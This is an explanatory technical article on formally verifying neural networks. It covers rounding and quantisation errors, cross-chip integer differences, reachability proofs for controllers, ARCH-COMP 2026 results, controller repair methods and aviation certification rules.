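Extra digits reduce the largest possible rounding error, but they can break a property that held with fewer digits. The weight 0.8 becomes 0.75 when stored in steps of 1/8, which meets the limit, but 0.8125 in steps of 1/16, which exceeds it. The property holds again with steps of 1/64, which give 0.797, and fails again with steps of 1/256, which give 0.801.

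In a larger network, the margin has to cover many small errors. If a unit has 100 inputs between 0 and 1, and each weight is off by up to half of 0.0126, its sum can be off by up to 0.63. The zonotope method in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* bounds this kind of error, and a developer can subtract that bound from the margin proved for the original network.

### Floating-point arithmetic

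Ordinary processors use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. In single precision, the whole numbers that can be represented above 16,777,216 are at least two apart. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 therefore gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A chip that adds numbers in parallel may change the order from one run to the next.

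Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can invalidate a verifier's results. They found counterexamples to a complete verifier's robustness results for a trained network, and built networks that made an incomplete verifier produce wrong results.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish soundness for a network's exact mathematical output from soundness for the output the chip produces, which may differ. A verifier can account for rounding in its own calculations and still bound only the exact output. The researchers built networks that detect the order or precision of the chip's arithmetic and change their answers accordingly, and every verifier they tested failed to bound these networks' outputs correctly. Running the verifier at higher precision would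 not help, because it would still be analysing the exact model.

These networks were malicious, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured the effect in ordinary ones too. The certifier in that study multiplies a Lipschitz constant by the permitted change in the input, and declares the input robust if the winning class leads every other class by more than this product. On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for changes between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. The usual tests allow changes of 0.141 to 0.3, and Murray searched the test images at those sizes and found no false certificates.

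Murray then simulated an attacker who controls the weights. Adding one million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer, and subtracting the effect in the next layer, changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic. But single-precision numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so smaller differences are lost. The alteration lowered the digit recogniser's accuracy from 98.40 to 98.33 percent. The certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, and the search disproved 24 of those certificates. For the other two classifiers, it disproved 204 and 370.

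Murray's own certifier requires the lead to cover a bound on the rounding error as well. This requirement lost few certificates except on small colour images, and measuring a high-precision run of that model recovered most of the lost ones. A proof assistant checked the theory, but the Python program that applies it is unverified. For a developer who trained the model, a modest margin probably makes floating-point error a minor concern, but a model from an untrusted supplier needs a check that covers rounding.

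A more direct approach is to verify the C code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such tasks. ESBMC solved 162 in its best configuration, with no incorrect results. CBMC solved up to 375, but in that configuration it also reported 69 violations that did not exist. Verifying the code removes the need to assume that the program behaves like the model, but current tools leave most of these tasks unsolved.

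### Networks that use whole numbers

Many microcontrollers run 8-bit networks, which add whole numbers. The addition is exact in any order as long as no sum grows too large for its storage. Rounding happens when the program scales each sum back to 8 bits, and software libraries do this differently.

In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran one 8-bit image classifier, with identical weights and scales, on several kinds of hardware. Two processors that used the same integer routines agreed on all 1,000 test images. Pairs with different routines disagreed on 35 to 42 images, although overall accuracy was the same. The unquantised network gave identical predictions wherever Shin compared it. On one Qualcomm accelerator, the software ignored the supplied scales, and accuracy dropped from 75 to 0.5 percent without an error message. The classifier was far larger than a typical microcontroller model,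 and Shin tested only one unit of each device, so these rates may not apply to other models or devices. But a developer cannot assume that a proof based on one chip's arithmetic holds on another chip.

A verifier can model the integer arithmetic exactly by representing every bit as a true-or-false variable and describing additions and multiplications as logical formulas. *QNNVerifier* (Song, Manino and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that does this for the word length of the actual hardware. Giacobbe and colleagues had earlier used bit-level formulas in this way, and their results could differ greatly from those for the same network in real or floating-point arithmetic, according to *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021).

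Recording a 16-bit partial sum for every weight produces a much larger formula. For an ACAS Xu network, this would take roughly 200,000 true-or-false variables, while an exact verifier working with real numbers has at most 300 either-or choices to make.

The worst case may also be harder in theory. Henzinger and colleagues proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) that verification is PSPACE-hard when properties can refer to individual bits. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and most theorists believe that its hardest problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer showed in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) that verifying a network already stored at a fixed precision is NP-complete, as for real-number networks,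 even with bit-level properties. The harder result applies when the arithmetic is specified separately from the network. For ordinary limits on inputs and outputs, the practical difficulty is therefore the size of the formulas rather than a higher complexity class.

Very small devices allow a simpler proof, which is to test every possible input. A network with three 8-bit inputs has 16.8 million possible input combinations. A chip that runs the network 10,000 times per second could try them all in 28 minutes, which would test the real program with the chip's own rounding. Four inputs would take five days, and five would take about three and a half years.

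### Files, units and sensors

A verifier usually reads a copy of the network translated into a file format called ONNX. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that this format has no formal definition of what each operation computes. Its documentation explains the convolution operator in a single sentence and gives no formula. The verifier and the device may therefore interpret the same file differently.

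Cordeiro and colleagues also describe an "embedding gap" between the physical quantities in a property and the numbers that enter the network. If a controller expects distance in thousands of feet and the surrounding program supplies metres, the proof covers the wrong inputs. Developers can reduce this risk by adding the conversion to the network as an extra linear layer before verifying it, so that they can state the property in physical units. The proof still does not show that the sensor measures the distance correctly.

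### How a correct controller can cause a crash

Suppose a drone flies along a corridor whose walls are 2 m from the centre line. Its position relative to the centre line is x, and once per second the controller shifts it sideways by u, so its next position is x + u. An engineer proves that the controller always pushes towards the centre and never by more than 5 m. The rule u = −2.2x satisfies both requirements anywhere in the corridor. But a drone that starts at x = 1 moves to −1.2, then 1.44, then −1.73, and hits the wall on the next step. Every command satisfied both requirements, but each overshot the centre by more than the one before.

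The 2022 analysis of the ACAS Xu networks examined complete encounters in this way and found some that ended in collision. It assumed that the sensors were perfect, that the aircraft followed each advisory instantly and that the intruder flew straight, so neither sensor noise nor a maneuvering intruder caused the failures.

To prove that a controlled system is safe, a verifier computes its reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in at a given time. It repeats four steps:

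1. It starts with a set of possible states.
2. It bounds the controller's output over that set, using the methods already described for networks.
3. It bounds where the physical system could move before the controller next acts.
4. It checks the resulting set against the unsafe states and uses it as the starting set for the next round.

The sets must include every reachable state, so they tend to grow. Suppose the drone uses the safer rule u = −0.5x and starts between 0.9 and 1.1 m. Its distance from the centre halves with each one-second step, so the true range after one step is 0.45 to 0.55 m. Interval arithmetic bounds u between −0.55 and −0.45 and adds this range to x as if the two were unrelated, which gives 0.35 to 0.65 m. The calculated range widens by half at each step, so after ten steps it is 11.5 m wide, while the true range is 0.2 mm wide.

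A zonotope avoids this problem by representing x as 1 + 0.1e and u as −0.5 − 0.05e, which add to exactly 0.5 + 0.05e. For curved motion, many tools use Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with an interval that covers its error. If the set still grows too large, the verifier can split the starting set and follow each part separately.

### ARCH-COMP 2026

The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares tools for this task. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report results from four tools on 12 problems involving cars, aircraft, robots and pendulums. The controllers had at most 1,000 units and five hidden layers. The table shows some results for three of the tools.

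| Task | Hidden units | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance for 5 s | 100 | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor reaches and holds its altitude | 192 | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 58 min | Not settled |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 128 | Proved, 7 min | Proved, 2 min | Not settled |
| Same robot task, robust training | 128 | Proved, 2 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 8 s |
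| Spacecraft limits its speed while docking | 512 | Not settled | No result listed | Not settled |

The two robot controllers have the same layout, so robust training alone made CORA's proof about 180 times as fast. The docking problem has remained unsolved because its speed limit depends nonlinearly on distance. JuliaReach could prove safety only after halving the range of starting velocities. Balancing a pole on a cart is also difficult because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, and the calculated set of reachable states can grow at each of those 500 steps. CORA completed that proof only for a smaller range of starting states.

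The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as acting continuously instead of at fixed intervals. It found a violation in a pendulum task that the other three tools had proved safe. The weights were identical, so a proof about a controller also depends on the timing of the program that runs it.

Another task uses nine small networks to advise a pilot when to climb or descend. The aircraft is descending and starts 129 to 133 ft above an intruder. The property requires at least 100 ft of vertical separation for the next ten seconds. When the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, the tools proved safety for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 ft per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. With the worst permitted acceleration, only the descent at 19.5 ft per second was safe.

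The networks may not be the cause of the violations at the two fastest rates. The pilot can accelerate at no more than a third of gravity. At 28.5 ft per second, even accelerating upward at that rate from the start leaves a separation of 97 ft after two seconds. At 25.5 ft per second, an aircraft that starts 129 ft above the intruder ends up 99.5 ft above it. No advice could have satisfied the property for the whole starting range, so no repair to these networks could either. The aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally, so a violation is not itself a near collision.

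The set of solved problems barely changed from 2025, although JuliaReach became considerably faster. Sasaki and colleagues note that verifiers can handle much larger networks when analysing them in isolation.

### Repairing a controller without breaking it

Changing a controller's weights changes every later state of the system, so a repair for one starting state can cause failures from another. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a program called ISAR. ISAR divides the possible starting states into small regions and uses a verifier to find which regions are provably safe. It also simulates the system from 100 starting states in each region to find failures.

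ISAR then uses simulated annealing to make random changes to the weights. It usually keeps changes that improve the faulty region it is working on, and sometimes keeps slightly worse ones to avoid getting stuck. It rejects any change that makes a sampled state in a protected region fail. At the end, the verifier checks all the regions again.

| | Underwater vehicle | Car on a hill |
|---|---|---|
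| Regions | 2,000 | 900 |
| Regions with failures before repair | 896 | 523 |
| Of these, repaired | 730 (81.4%) | 123 (23.5%) |
| Regions proved safe before repair | 141 | 366 |
| Regions proved safe after repair | 173 | 469 |
| Proved regions lost | 0 | 0 |

A region counts as "repaired" if all 100 sampled states succeeded, even if the verifier did not prove the region safe. For the underwater vehicle, which had to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipe, 730 regions passed this test, but the number of proved regions rose by only 32. The verifier is incomplete, so many of the other regions may also be safe.

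Without protection, the same random search lost nine proved regions for the vehicle and 29 for the car. However, ISAR does not protect regions that have neither a proof nor a known failure. For the car, repairing 123 of the 523 faulty regions should have left 400, but Lu and colleagues report 410. If these figures are right, about ten regions with no known failure developed one during the repair.

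The verifier runs only at the start and end because it is slow. Checking each region of the car problem took about 33 minutes, so checking all 900 on the researchers' 40 processors would take around 12 hours.

*Safe-by-Repair* (Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2021) uses a network whose structure makes local changes easier. The network's output always equals one of a list of linear functions, each with its own weights. The method first finds new weights for the function that is active at a known bad state, limiting their size so that the system cannot move from a verified safe region to the unsafe one within a set number of steps. It then adjusts the other functions so that the repaired one stays active at that state. Both steps are convex optimisation problems, which solvers handle efficiently.

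The researchers corrupted 25 of 1,850 training examples so that a simulated car would steer into a forbidden area, then repaired one bad state in about eight seconds. The test is weak evidence that the repair preserves safe behaviour, because the guarantee covered only seven steps of 0.01 seconds. The car travels 2 cm in that time, and the safe region was more than 2 m from the forbidden area, so no controller could have broken the guarantee.

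### Guards and fallbacks

A proof applies only to inputs that satisfy its precondition, so the device should check each input before using the network's output. If the precondition is a range for each input, the check takes two comparisons per input, and engineers can verify that code by conventional means. Deciding what the device should do when the check fails is harder. A hand prosthesis might hold its position, but an aircraft in flight needs another source of advice.

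ACAS Xu already has a fallback in its original tables. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) proposes a hybrid that keeps parts of the tables alongside the networks. Verification determines in advance where the networks' advice is acceptable. In flight, the program uses the networks in those regions and the tables everywhere else. This needs more memory than the networks alone, but the system can be used even if verification is incomplete. Better proofs would reduce how much of the tables must be kept. The hybrid reproduces the tables' decisions acceptably, so its safety in complete encounters still depends on how safe the tables are.

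Lu and colleagues point out that a fault covered by a guard will return if someone reuses the network without that guard.

### Industrial trials

In *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on a convolutional network used for maintenance. The network estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from a recent window of sensor data. The properties to verify include stability (small sensor errors should change the estimate only slightly) and monotonicity (signs of greater damage should not lengthen the estimate). An engineer can justify both from knowledge of how parts wear out. A network with both properties can still be inaccurate, so developers also need to test it on real wear data.

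Collins also contributed networks and properties of this kind to the annual verification competition. The project suits current verifiers because the network has a single output and a clear physical interpretation.

Vision systems are harder to verify. Guidotti and colleagues describe an electronic rear-view mirror that the Italian company Abinsula was developing in 2022, with four cameras recording at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. The network they considered best for detecting objects had 109 convolutional layers, while the networks in the 2021 verification competition had at most 11. They planned to try pruning, quantisation and verifying only part of the network. Verifying one part would support a claim about the whole mirror only if the developers could also show what inputs the rest of the network can pass to that part.

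### Certification rules

EASA has moved from guidance towards formal rules. The 2024 edition of its concept paper covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. It calls for separate checks on the trained model and on the "inference model" that runs on the target hardware. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in a consultation document, NPA 2025-07. The proposal is not binding until EASA adopts a final text.

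The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for developing and approving aviation products that contain machine learning. The standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, was still a draft in late 2025.

EASA's guidance accepts formal methods, alongside testing and statistical evidence, as one way to show that a model is stable and robust, but it does not require a formal proof. For conventional aircraft software, the supplement DO-333 already lets developers replace some tests with formal analysis if they justify why the method is sound. Many neural network verifiers are sound only up to rounding errors, so a developer would have to explain why those errors cannot affect the result.

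EASA's concept paper and the draft standard both cover models that finish learning before approval. They would not cover a hand controller that updates itself whenever its user repeats a gesture, even if it were part of an aircraft. A repair made after approval is a change to the design, so the developer has to assess its effect on safety. Retraining can alter every output, so the developer may have to produce most of the earlier evidence again. A patch that provably leaves the outputs for distant inputs unchanged could let the developer keep more of that evidence, but the patched program would still need new checks on the chip and in the complete system.
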